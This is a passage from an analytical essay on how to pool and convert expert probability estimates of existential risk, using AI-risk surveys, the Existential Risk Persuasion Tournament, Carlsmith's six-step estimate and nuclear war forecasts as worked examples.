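| 2024 | 3 | 1,489 | 18.2% | 18.3% | 51% |

The pooled mean fell between 2022 and 2023 and then rose again, but most of the fall comes from a change in the mix of questions. The mean for the general question alone went up slightly in 2023 and again in 2024. In 2022, just over half of the pooled answers were to the control question, which gets the highest numbers, and there was no 100-year question. In 2023, only a quarter were to the control question, and another quarter were to the 100-year question, which gets the lowest. If we leave out the 100-year group and give the other two their 2022 weights, the 2023 mean is 17.9%, only 0.3 points below the 2022 figure.

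Comparing 2023 with 2024 is safer if AI Impacts gave each version to the same proportion of respondents in both years. In that case, the share of respondents who gave a probability of 10% or more rose by about four percentage points, more than chance would usually produce in samples this large.

The 2024 figures also move the pooled floor for the median to 10%, because 51% of respondents gave at least that much. That share has a standard error of 1.3 points, so the true share could easily be slightly below half. As in 2023, the pooled floor equals the median for the general question asked directly, which was 10% this time. The stronger floor may still conflict with that median, depending on the median of the control group alone. If the control group's median was also 10%, the medians agree.

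The mix of versions also matters when comparing subgroups within a wave, but random assignment gives each large subgroup roughly the same mix. We can therefore compare their pooled answers even if the questions aren't properly nested. Grace does this to check whether people with a strong interest in AI risk produced the result. Among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the pooled median in 2023 was also 5%.

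### What the 5% claim rests on

In the 2023 survey, the 1,321 people who answered the general question had a median answer of 5%. AI Impacts chose them at random, so they are a fair sample of all the respondents. This supports the claim that the median researcher in the survey put the general risk at 5% or more. The claim doesn't need Grace's inference, nesting, or any assumption about how people would have answered a question they didn't see.

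The 100-year group, whose median was also 5%, adds independent support. Its question is clearly nested in the general one, so Grace's argument here depends only on the coherence premise and random assignment, and nothing in the results suggests that either is false.

The control group's question may not be nested in the general one. If it isn't, its 661 answers can't serve as a floor for the general risk, but we can leave them out. The other two groups contain 1,976 people, with a pooled mean of 15.6%, a median of 5% and 45% of answers at 10% or more, so the floor for the median is still 5%. The control group does show that describing the cause differently didn't bring the median below 5%.

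AI Impacts also points to a separate question, which all respondents received, about the long-run impact of machines that can do every task. In 2023 the median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%, and Grace and colleagues report that 58% of respondents gave at least 5%. This is reassuring as a check on wording, but it doesn't give a floor of 5% for the general question, because the answers are conditional on such machines existing. Respondents may also have counted as extremely bad some outcomes that fall short of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

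The 10% floor in 2023 has no comparable support. It comes from the control group alone, and the direct answers contradict it. The pooled mean is also not a better estimate of the general risk than the mean of the 1,321 direct answers. Pooling reduces the standard error from 0.63 to 0.46 points, but it mixes in questions whose means are up to 3.2 points away.

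## Combining answers when the same people answered every version

Even when the same people answer every version, researchers have to choose how to pool the probabilities given for each version into a single number. The usual choices are the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. To pool n answers, one multiplies their odds, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

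O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and P = O / (1 + O).

This method is much more sensitive to very low answers than the mean is. If one person says 50% and another says 1%, the method gives 9.1%. If the second person says 0.01% instead, it gives 1%. The mean barely moves, from 25.5% to 25.0%.

### Which averages keep the order

Suppose each person gives one probability that a catastrophe happens within the century and another that it first happens later. Each person's probability that it ever happens is the sum of the two.

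| Respondent | Within the century | Later | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 21% |
| 2 | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| 3 | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Mean | 12% | 7% | 19% |
| Median | 5% | 1% | 21% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.8% | 0% | 16.2% |

All three averages are higher for "ever" than for "within the century". If everyone is coherent, nobody's answer falls when the question widens from "within the century" to "ever", so the mean and median can't fall. Grace makes the same argument about the split sample. The geometric mean of odds can't fall either, because odds rise with probability.

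If everyone answered both questions and the mean for the century is higher than the mean for all time, at least one person contradicted themselves. But means in the right order don't show that everyone was consistent. If nine people answer 10% for the century and 20% for all time, and a tenth person answers 50% and 5%, the means are 14% and 18.5%, which are in the right order despite the tenth person's contradiction.

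The combined answers can also come out in the wrong order when everyone is coherent but different people skip different questions. Suppose respondent 1 skips the century question and respondent 3 skips the "ever" question. The century mean is then 17.5% (from 5% and 30%), and the "ever" mean is 13.5% (from 21% and 6%). The medians here equal the means, and the geometric mean of odds is also higher for the century (13.1%) than for "ever" (11.5%). *Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* makes the general point that simple averaging requires every expert to be coherent and to answer every question.

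The easiest repair is to compare only people who answered both questions, though this changes whose opinion the averages describe.

Removing outliers can cause the same trouble, depending on how it is done. Dropping a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers to each question is safe, for the same reason that the median is. A rule based on distance from the other answers is not. A common one discards any answer more than one and a half times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. Suppose five people give these answers:

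- Century: 1%, 2%, 5%, 20%, 45%
- Ever: 8%, 9%, 10%, 20%, 50%

Each person's two answers are coherent. For the question about this century, the quartiles are 2% and 20% and the cutoff is 47%, so the 45% answer stays and the mean is 14.6%. For the question about whether it will ever happen, the quartiles are 9% and 20% and the cutoff is 36.5%, so the 50% answer is removed and the mean drops from 19.4% to 11.75%, below the century mean. If an analyst has good reason to distrust someone's answer to one question, removing that person from both is safer.

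### Additivity

Keeping the order is a fairly weak requirement. The probabilities for "within the century" and "later" should also add up to the probability for "ever". All three respondents' answers meet this condition, called additivity.

The means also add up, since 12% plus 7% is 19%. This always works, because the mean of the sums equals the sum of the means. The medians don't add up here, since 5% plus 1% is 6%, but the median for "ever" is 21%. Respondent 1 puts most of the risk after this century and respondent 3 puts most of it in this century, so the median for each period is low even though two of the three respondents give at least 21% overall.

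The medians for the two periods can also add up to more than the median for ever. If three people answer 0% and 5%, 5% and 0%, and 5% and 5% for the two periods, the median is 5% for each period and also 5% for ever. Subtracting one median from another is therefore risky. In the table, it gives 16% for later, but the median answer for later is 1%.

Another problem with the geometric mean of odds is that a single answer of zero makes the result zero. Respondent 3's 0% for later makes the pooled probability 0%, even though respondent 1 answered 20%. Replacing the zero with a small number helps only if there is a reason to choose that number, because the choice changes the result. With 0.1%, the pooled probability for later is 1.3%, and with 0.0001% it is 0.14%.

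In a large group, a single answer of 0% matters less. Among 88 people, replacing it with one in a billion instead of one in a million lowers the pooled odds by only about 8%. With ten such answers, the same change lowers them by more than half. Replacing zeros can also make a person's coherent answers incoherent. If someone answers 0% for the century and 0.01% for ever, changing only the zero to 0.1% makes the century answer higher than the answer for ever. Raising every answer below 0.1% to 0.1% avoids this.

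### Why no method does everything

An analyst can add up each person's answers for the two periods and then pool the totals, or pool the answers for each period and then add the results. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) uses the term "marginalization property" for the requirement that both routes give the same result. McConway proved in 1981 that when there are at least three possible outcomes, only a linear pool satisfies this requirement. A linear pool is a weighted average of people's probabilities in which each person's weight stays the same for every event. The ordinary mean is a linear pool that weights everyone equally.

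Strictly, a pool can also mix in a fixed forecast and keep the property, but then it would change even a unanimous answer. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) cite a closely related result in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*. With more than two outcomes, linear pooling is the only method that leaves unanimous forecasts unchanged and calculates each event's pooled probability only from people's probabilities for that event.

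The example has three outcomes, since the catastrophe can happen within the century, later or never. With only "yes" and "no", the geometric mean of odds is consistent, because pooling the "no" probabilities gives exactly 100% minus the pooled "yes" probability.

The analyst can restore additivity by pooling all three outcomes together. This means taking the geometric mean of the three people's probabilities for each outcome, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 100%. In the example this gives 6.2% for the century, 0% for later and 93.8% for never. The total for "ever" is therefore 6.2%, whereas pooling the "ever" answers directly gave 16.2%, so the same people's beliefs produce different totals depending on how the analyst divides up the future.

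#### New evidence

The main theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds is about how experts update on new evidence. Suppose two experts put an event at 10% and 50%, then see evidence that both consider nine times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Bayes' rule multiplies each expert's odds by nine, which raises their probabilities to 50% and 90%.

| Method | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
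|---|---|---|
| Mean | 79.4% | 70% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 75% | 75% |

A pooling method is externally Bayesian if updating everyone's probabilities on the same evidence and then pooling them gives the same answer as pooling first and then updating. Genest showed in 1984 that logarithmic pooling has this property. For a yes-or-no question, logarithmic pooling with equal weights is the geometric mean of odds. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) adds that no other method has the property if the pooled value for each outcome depends only on that outcome and people's probabilities for it. The weights must also sum to one.

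So each method has a property that the other lacks, and *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes, citing O'Hagan and colleagues, that no formula can have both. The paper also mentions an objection by Lindley and by Genest and Zidek that a pooled forecast isn't any one person's belief, so there's no reason it should behave like one. This seems right if the pooled numbers only describe a group, but less convincing if someone will use them to make decisions, because incoherent numbers can lead to inconsistent choices.

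Both properties have critics. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) argues that marginalization can waste information. In its example, someone asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and the professors also give probabilities that he is an extraterrestrial. If one of them takes the extraterrestrial theory seriously, it makes sense to ignore that professor on the question of residence too. A pool that uses only the answers about residence, with weights fixed in advance, can't do this. This is a reason to consider survey respondents' other answers when setting their weights, and then to use the same weights for every version of the question.

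The mean's failure to update properly is also less serious than it looks, because it occurs only if the weights stay equal after evidence that favours one expert. Suppose the evidence had a 90% chance of appearing if the event was going to happen and a 10% chance otherwise. The expert who said 50% then gave the evidence a 50% probability, and the one who said 10% gave it 18%, so its appearance should increase the first expert's credibility. Weighting their updated forecasts in proportion to these probabilities gives 79.4%, exactly the result of pooling first and then updating.

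#### Accuracy

In two comparisons on questions with known outcomes, the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than both the mean and the median. Satopää and colleagues (2014) used forecasts by about 1,300 people for 69 geopolitical questions. A later comparison used 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. It measured accuracy by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The geometric mean of odds scored 0.130, the median 0.134 and the mean 0.138. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the mean's score to 0.122, a larger gain than switching from the mean to the geometric mean of odds.

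This evidence is of limited use for extinction risk, where nobody can check the forecasts. The geometric mean of odds also tends to give more extreme probabilities than the mean, which helps if forecasters are underconfident. Critics suggest that this explains its advantage in these tests. If so, the advantage wouldn't carry over to a group that is already overconfident.

Mennen argues for averaging the probabilities in *Average probabilities, not log odds*. In his example, two experts say 1% and 10%, and you have no idea which to trust. The mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the correct probability is 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if each expert has part of the relevant evidence.

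The choice of pooling method also depends on which errors matter. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes a result by Neyman and Roughgarden that matches each proper scoring rule (one that rewards people for reporting their true beliefs) with the pooling method that guarantees the largest improvement over trusting a randomly chosen expert.

For the Brier score, this method is the mean. If two experts answer 10% and 50%, using one of their answers at random gives an expected score of 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. Answering 30% gives 0.49 and 0.09, an improvement of 0.04 either way. For the logarithmic score, which penalises people according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the matching method is the geometric mean of odds. Forecasts of 0.01% and 1% can get very different logarithmic scores, but their Brier scores are nearly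 the same.

#### Pushing forecasts towards 0 or 1

Some forecasters "extremize" the pooled forecast to correct for underconfidence, moving it away from 50% by raising its odds to a power greater than one. Satopää and colleagues found that powers between about 1.2 and 3.9 worked best on their data. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 made the logarithmic score worse, but 1.5 helped on more recent questions.

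Raising the pooled odds to the same power for every question keeps the answers in order, because higher odds stay higher. In the three-person example, squaring the odds for both questions lowers the century probability from 5.8% to 0.4% and the "ever" probability from 16.2% to 3.6%. But if an analyst squares only the "ever" odds, the "ever" probability falls to 3.6%, below the 5.8% for the century. The order could easily reverse like this if someone chooses a separate power for each time window based on past performance.

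Extremizing also breaks additivity, even for means. Squaring the odds turns 12%, 7% and their sum, 19%, into 1.8%, 0.6% and 5.2%. Extremizing can be hard to justify at all for low probabilities. The 0.4% for the century is lower than any answer the three people gave.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. This survey, by Ezra Karger and colleagues, produced the 3% median for extinction from AI by 2100. The 169 participants included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts on mostly short-run questions. The institute's post with Rose Hadshar swaps these two numbers, but it also reports answers from 88 superforecasters, more than the 80 it lists. Participants discussed the questions in teams, wrote down their reasons and could revise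 their forecasts.

A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 remain. The medians were:

| Group | Cause and outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | AI, catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters | AI, extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | AI, catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
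| AI experts | AI, extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | Any cause, catastrophe | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
| Superforecasters | Any cause, extinction | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

The windows are nested, and the values in every row rise from left to right. Extinction is also nested in catastrophe, even when the decline is slow, because a population that never lost more than 10% in five years would still be at about a fifth of its original size after 78 years, far above 5,000 people. In each group, extinction has a lower median than catastrophe at every date. The superforecasters' medians for AI are also below those for any cause.

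The order therefore holds throughout, but this doesn't show that every participant gave coherent answers. The respondents also weren't exactly the same for each question, since 30 experts answered the one about AI catastrophe and 29 answered the one about AI extinction.

A small change in who answers can change the median considerably. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters answered further questions about extinction, this time assuming very advanced AI arrives by 2070. Hadshar and the institute recalculated the original median for those 78 people only. Leaving out the other ten of the original 88 lowered it from 0.38% to 0.225%. Without this correction, part of the difference between the original question and the later ones would have come from the change in respondents.

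Additivity is harder to check. Superforecasters gave separate probabilities for several causes by 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Pathogens, natural and engineered | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Non-anthropogenic | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Any cause, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% |

The listed causes add up to most of the total for catastrophe but less than half of it for extinction. Medians can leave a gap like this even if the list is complete and each person's answers add up, because different people may worry about different causes. So the gap doesn't prove that superforecasters gave about a 0.5% chance to extinction from something not on the list, though they may have. The figures for pathogens are also sums of two medians, from a survey after the tournament. Means for the same people would show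 whether the group's answers were additive, after allowing for overlapping and unlisted causes.

For risks this small, though, the mean can depend almost entirely on one person. If one of 88 superforecasters gave 20% to extinction by 2030 and everyone else gave zero, the mean would be 0.23%, more than 2,000 times the published median. The geometric mean of odds can instead depend on one very low answer. According to a discussion under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the lowest superforecaster answer for AI extinction by 2030 was 0 at every stage of the tournament. If that was a true zero and not a rounded figure, the group's geometric mean of odds is zero.

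#### Whether some participants deserve more weight

The tournament rewarded people for predicting other participants' long-run forecasts. The 16 superforecasters who made up the best fifth of their group at this had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100. The best fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. In both subgroups, the medians keep the same order across time windows and outcomes.

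There is little evidence so far that these people are also better at forecasting extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-run risk, so weighting by short-run accuracy gives no clear reason to raise or lower the estimates.

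Pooled median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual ones, but they didn't beat simply extending past trends. Pooling also can't remove an error that most people share. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%.

The expert group may also be a poor sample, which no choice of average can correct. AI Impacts raised this concern before the results came out, noting that the organisers had invited Zach Stein-Perlman as an AI expert when he wasn't one.

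### Choosing an average

The more people disagree, the more the choice of average matters. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. With the two figures weighted equally, the mean is 10.1% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%. Both are coherent summaries of the disagreement, but they would support very different policies.

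The mean is the right default for calculations that add, subtract or compare parts of a risk, including splitting an "ever" probability into periods, dividing a total among exclusive causes and working out expected losses. If the result depends heavily on a few extreme answers, it is better to show how much they change it than to switch to medians partway through.

The median best describes what a typical respondent thinks. It is robust to outliers and zeros, and it keeps the answers to nested questions in order. But the sum of two medians is not necessarily the median of the combined risk, and the difference between two medians is not necessarily the median for the period in between.

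The geometric mean of odds works well for a single forecast of a yes-or-no event when respondents have different evidence and their very low probabilities are meaningful, but not when many people answer zero or when the probabilities of the parts have to add up to the total. Extremizing it is justified only if there is evidence that similar groups have been underconfident on similar questions, and there is no such evidence for human extinction.

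Whichever average an analyst picks, they should use the same respondents, weights and treatment of outliers and zeros for all the nested questions. Otherwise, a narrower risk may come out as more probable than the broader one that contains it because of the analysis rather than the respondents' beliefs.

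## Converting an estimate from one time window to another

Averaging estimates of a risk only makes sense if they answer the same question, and experts who publish estimates rarely choose the same time window. One estimate covers the next decade, another the years before 2070, and a third all time. Converting them to a common window requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over the years, and the result can depend more on that assumption than on the original estimate.

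### Hazard

The simplest assumption is that every year is equally dangerous. Let the hazard, h, be the probability that the event happens in a given year, provided that it has not happened before. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h. The chance of getting through two is (1 − h)(1 − h), and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − h)^T. In every other case the event happens at some point during those years, so

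P(within T years) = 1 − (1 − h)^T.

Solving for h turns the probability for a whole window into a yearly one:

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

For a risk of 5% per century, the annual hazard h is 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.051%. Dividing 5% by 100 gives almost the same number, 0.050%, but this shortcut becomes less accurate as the risk grows. A 50% risk per century is 0.69% a year, while dividing by 100 gives 0.5%. A hazard of 2% a year is an 87% risk per century, while multiplying by 100 gives an impossible 200%.

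A probability P over T years also converts directly to 1 − (1 − P)^(S/T) over S years, without a yearly figure. For example, 5% per century is about 0.5% per decade, 9.75% over two centuries and 40% over a thousand years.

A constant hazard suits some natural risks. In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), Toby Ord argues that the natural risk of extinction can't be as high as 1% per century, because humanity has already lasted about 2,000 centuries. At 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long is 0.99^2000, roughly 1 in 540 million. At 1 in 10,000 per century, Ord's own figure for natural risk, the chance is 82%. The calculation relies on large asteroids and volcanic eruptions being about as common in one century as in another. It doesn't apply to nuclear weapons or AI, which have existed for only about one century.

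### Why an "ever" answer below 100% needs a falling hazard

At a constant hazard, any event becomes practically certain over a long enough period. A hazard of 0.051% a year, for example, gives a probability of 99.4% over 10,000 years. So anyone who gives less than 100% to an "ever" question must expect the hazard to fall towards zero eventually. It may rise first, but it must then fall fast enough for the yearly hazards to add up to a finite total. If the risk is 10% this century and halves in each later one, the probability for all time is only 18.7%.

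People may expect the hazard to fall for different reasons. Engineers may make the technology safe, or governments may ban it. Something else may also end humanity first. If the hazard from AI and the combined hazard from all other causes were equal and constant forever, each would have a 50% chance of ending humanity first, so the "ever" answer for AI would be 50%. A person who doesn't know how dangerous the technology is should also lower their estimate of the hazard after each century without a disaster, because the milder possibilities become more credible.

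### The risk that remains after the century

Suppose someone gives a probability C to a catastrophe within the century and E to a catastrophe ever. Let R be the probability that it happens later, provided that the century passes without it. The catastrophe happens either within the century or after a safe century, so

E = C + (1 − C)R, and therefore R = (E − C) / (1 − C).

AI Impacts' 2023 means (14.4% for 100 years and 16.2% for all time) give R = 1.8/85.6, or about 2.1%. A respondent with these estimates would have to believe that almost nine-tenths of the risk falls within the century. If humanity reached 2123 without an AI catastrophe, all of the remaining future would carry about as much risk as 14 average years before that date.

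The medians were 5% for both questions, so R is zero. This requires the stronger belief that an AI catastrophe which hasn't happened by 2123 never will. Someone might believe this if they think the arrival of advanced AI will soon permanently determine whether humanity keeps control. The equal medians may also simply reflect rounding, since a person who thinks 4.7% and 5.3% would probably enter 5% for both, although their R is 0.6%.

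Neither figure for R is precise. Sampling error alone would allow the R calculated from the means to be anywhere from zero to about 4.5%. But the means rule out a constant hazard. At a constant hazard, a 14.4% risk over one century would become 26.7% over two, far more than the 16.2% that respondents gave for all time.

### A risk tied to one transition

A different model fits these answers much better. It treats the danger as coming from a single transition, such as the arrival of AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. If A(T) is the probability that the transition happens within T years, and c is the probability that it leads to a catastrophe soon afterwards, then

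P(within T years) = A(T) × c.

Suppose the technology has an 80% chance of arriving within the century and a 95% chance of ever arriving, and its arrival carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then 8% for the century and 9.5% for all time. If the century passes without a catastrophe, the remaining risk is 1.5/92, or 1.6%, not far from the 2.1% in the AI Impacts data.

Under this model, the probability of catastrophe over all time can't exceed c, the chance that the transition ends in catastrophe. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in the next ten years should give 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, for the next century if the hazard is constant. But if they think the transition has a 60% chance of happening in those ten years, c is 10/60, or 16.7%, and their probability for the century can't be higher than that. It could reach 65% only if they gave the transition at most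 about a 15% chance of happening in those ten years, which would put c at about 65% or more.

The ratio of the two AI Impacts means provides a rough check on the model. If c is the same whenever the transition comes, the ratio of 14.4 to 16.2 implies that 89% of the probability of the transition ever happening falls within the century. This is plausible for machines that can do every task, which respondents gave a 50% chance of existing by 2047. It fits badly with machines that can do every occupation, which they gave a 50% chance of existing by 2116. The chance by 2123 would be only slightly higher, and if that were 89% of the total, respondents would have to give such machines less than a 60% chance of ever existing. Perhaps they think the danger starts with less capable systems.

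Under the model, one reason estimates for 100 years might be lower than estimates for all time is that transformative AI might not arrive within the century. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Rob Bensinger's post presenting his survey, suggested that people who had earlier given lower estimates for about the next century might have thought transformative AI unlikely to arrive by then. But as far as the commenter knew, some of those people didn't think its arrival by then was very unlikely.

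Keeping c fixed is a simplification. A later arrival might be safer because people would have had longer to prepare. If c is 10% for an arrival within the century and 5% afterwards, the probability for all time in the example drops from 9.5% to 8.75%. But the danger might continue after the transition. If humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI, even a small constant hazard from it afterwards would raise the probability for all time.

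#### Carlsmith's estimate for 2070

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, builds his estimate in this way. He gives a 65% chance that by 2070 people will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how to gain power. He then gives probabilities for five further steps, each of which assumes the earlier ones:

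- There are strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
- Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
- Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
- This grows into permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans (40%).
- The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

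Multiplying all six factors gives 5.1%. Without the first factor, the product is 7.9%, which serves as c. If such systems had a 90% chance of arriving by some later date and nothing else changed, the risk by that date would be 7.1%. Under a constant hazard, his 5.1% over 49 years would become 10.2% over a century, which exceeds the transition model's maximum of 7.9% for any date.

The 7.9% is probably a little low as a ceiling, because all six steps have to happen by 2070 and a system that arrives in 2068 has hardly any time left to disempower humanity. Carlsmith says only that his numbers would be higher for later dates, or if one assumes that sufficiently advanced systems arrive.

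In May 2022 he increased his estimate for 2070 to more than 10%. A higher probability of arrival can't fully explain the increase, because the product would be only 7.9% even if arrival were certain. He must also have become more pessimistic about at least one later step, or about catastrophes outside the six-step argument. The uncertainty in these figures is a bigger problem than the choice of window. When he tried low and high values for each step, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

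### Averages don't convert like individual answers

The formulas apply to one person's beliefs. Applying them to a group's average gives the wrong answer when people disagree, even if each person believes the hazard is constant over time.

Suppose one respondent thinks the hazard is 0.01% a year and another thinks it is 1% a year. The last column of this table converts their average 100-year probability, 32.2%, as though it were one person's answer.

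| Window | Respondent 1 | Respondent 2 | Average of their answers | Converted from the 100-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.1% | 9.6% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| 100 years | 1.0% | 63.4% | 32.2% | 32.2% |
| 200 years | 2.0% | 86.6% | 44.3% | 54.0% |
| 1,000 years | 9.5% | 100.0% | 54.8% | 97.9% |

Converting the average to a longer window gives too high a number, and converting it to a shorter one gives too low a number. Over 200 years the error is almost ten percentage points. Over 1,000 years the converted figure is close to 100%, although one of the two people thinks the event will probably not happen.

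This happens because the second respondent's probability is already 63.4% after one century, so the second century can add at most 36.6 points. Converting the average does not account for this limit. Suppose an observer trusts both respondents equally at the start. If a century passes without the event, the observer should lower their confidence in the second respondent from 50% to 27%, because that respondent considered a safe century much less likely. Because the respondents disagree, the observer's risk falls from 32.2% for the first century to 17.8% for the second, even though neither respondent believes the hazard is falling.

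When the window doubles, an individual answer p becomes 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². The average of p² equals the square of the mean answer plus the variance (the square of the standard deviation). Converting the mean answer therefore gives a higher result than averaging the converted answers, and the difference is exactly the variance.

The 100-year answers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had a standard deviation of 22.2 points. If every respondent believed in a constant hazard, converting the group mean to 200 years would therefore overstate their mean by 0.222², or 4.9 points, giving 26.7% instead of 21.8%. The lower figure slightly weakens the case against a constant hazard, but it is still well above the survey's 16.2% for all time.

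The median is easier to convert. Converting every answer from one window to another at a constant hazard keeps the answers in the same order, so converting the median gives the median of the converted answers. With an even number of people, the two can differ slightly because the median is the average of the two middle answers. The result still depends on the assumption that each person's hazard is constant.

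Averaging yearly hazards instead makes the problem worse. The two respondents' hazards average 0.505% a year, which compounds to 39.7% over a century, but their own answers for the century average 32.2%.

### Nuclear war

A constant hazard is more defensible for a risk that recurs every year and that no single transition settles, such as nuclear war. Forecasters have estimated the probability of nuclear war over many time windows. Luisa Rodriguez (2019), in a post for the research group Rethink Priorities, converted several of these forecasts into yearly rates. Her sources included a 2005 survey of proliferation experts by US Senator Richard Lugar, a 2008 survey on global catastrophic risks, a 2015 survey by the Project for the Study of the 21st Century (PS21), and 2018 forecasts by superforecasters at the company Good Judgment.

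| Forecast | Event | Window | Probability | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar, 2005 | Nuclear attack | 5 years | 10% | 2.09% |
| Lugar, 2005 | Nuclear attack | 10 years | 20% | 2.21% |
| Catastrophic risks survey, 2008 | Nuclear war killing at least a million people | To 2100 | about 30% | 0.39% |
| PS21, 2015 | Nuclear war between the US and Russia | 20 years | 4.72% | 0.24% |
| Good Judgment, 2018 | Nuclear attack by a state, killing at least one person | To January 2021 | 1% | 0.40% |

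(The 30% is worked back from the yearly rate.)

The two Lugar figures can be used to test whether the hazard is constant, since both windows start at the same time. A 10% chance in the first five years and a 20% chance in ten imply an 11% chance in the second five years if the first five pass without an attack. So these experts' answers were nearly consistent with a constant hazard, at least over ten years. No attack happened in either window, but this is weak evidence against their estimates because they gave an 80% chance to ten years without an attack.

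Rodriguez added a historical rate of 1.4% a year, from one wartime use of nuclear weapons in 74 years. She put little weight on it, mainly because the US was the only nuclear power in 1945 and did not have to fear retaliation. For a war between the US and Russia, she also used a 2013 study of near misses, with a median of 0.9% a year for an accidental war. Her simple averages were 1.1% a year for any nuclear war and 0.38% a year for one between the US and Russia.

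If the yearly risk stays constant at 1.1%, the chance of nuclear war within a century is 67%. But her sources disagree by a factor of more than five, so averaging their yearly rates overstates the risk over a long window. Converting each source's estimate to a century before averaging, and counting the Lugar survey once, gives 57%. For a war between the US and Russia, the two methods give 32% and 27%.

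Uncertainty within a single source has the same effect. The 90% interval in the near-miss study runs from 0.02% to 7% a year, which becomes 2% to 99.9% over a century.

Rodriguez notes that the conversion treats each year as independent, "which isn't actually the case". A crisis can last for several years, and an arms treaty can reduce the danger for decades. One commenter asked whether she thought the risk was changing, and whether estimates made as long ago as 2005 needed adjusting. She had already warned that the Good Judgment forecasts were based on the politics of their time and so were of little use for judging the risk of a US–Russia exchange after 2020. A 30-month forecast and a 92-year forecast look alike as yearly rates, but only the second covers the late 21st century. The events also differ. An attack that kills one person would count in the last row of the table but not in the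 third.

### AI estimates with different windows

The best comparisons need no conversion, because the windows already match or one contains the other. In 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed 75 safety and governance researchers, whose estimates had a mean of 12% for the next 50 years and 23% for any time, with medians of 5% and 10%. The 50-year window ends in 2070, like Carlsmith's, and his first estimate of about 5% matches the median. But he counted only catastrophes from AI systems that seek power, whereas the researchers were also supposed to count misuse of AI by people. So he was probably more worried than the median respondent about the kind of catastrophe that both estimates cover.

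Monotonicity implies that this group's mean 100-year probability should lie between 12% and 23%. Extending the 12% at a constant hazard gives 22.6%, which would leave almost no risk after the first century. The true figure could well be lower, because individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%, according to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Converting each answer separately would avoid the error from averaging first, but *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* gives only abbreviated results.

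In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord gave unaligned AI about a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. AI Impacts' 100-year question covers the same length of time, and Ord's estimate falls between its median of 5% and mean of 14.4%. The scope of the cause matters more than the three-year difference in start dates, which has little effect. MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), lists five kinds of AI danger, from systems that pursue their own goals to deliberate misuse, and finds it unclear which of them Ord meant to include. The comparison is fair only if he meant to include most of them.

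In the comments, MichaelA points out that an older survey asked about the period before 2100, while Ord's window runs to 2120. If the hazard is constant, shortening Ord's window by 20 years lowers his 10% estimate to 8.1%. Ord says his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so this two-point adjustment is hardly worth making.

Ord's probability for all future time is harder to infer. He gives roughly even odds that AI agents able to outperform humans at almost every task will arrive within the century. If nearly all of his 10% comes from such agents, c is about 20%, and his "ever" probability should be between 10% and 20%. A constant hazard would push that probability past 20% in the third century and eventually toward 100%.

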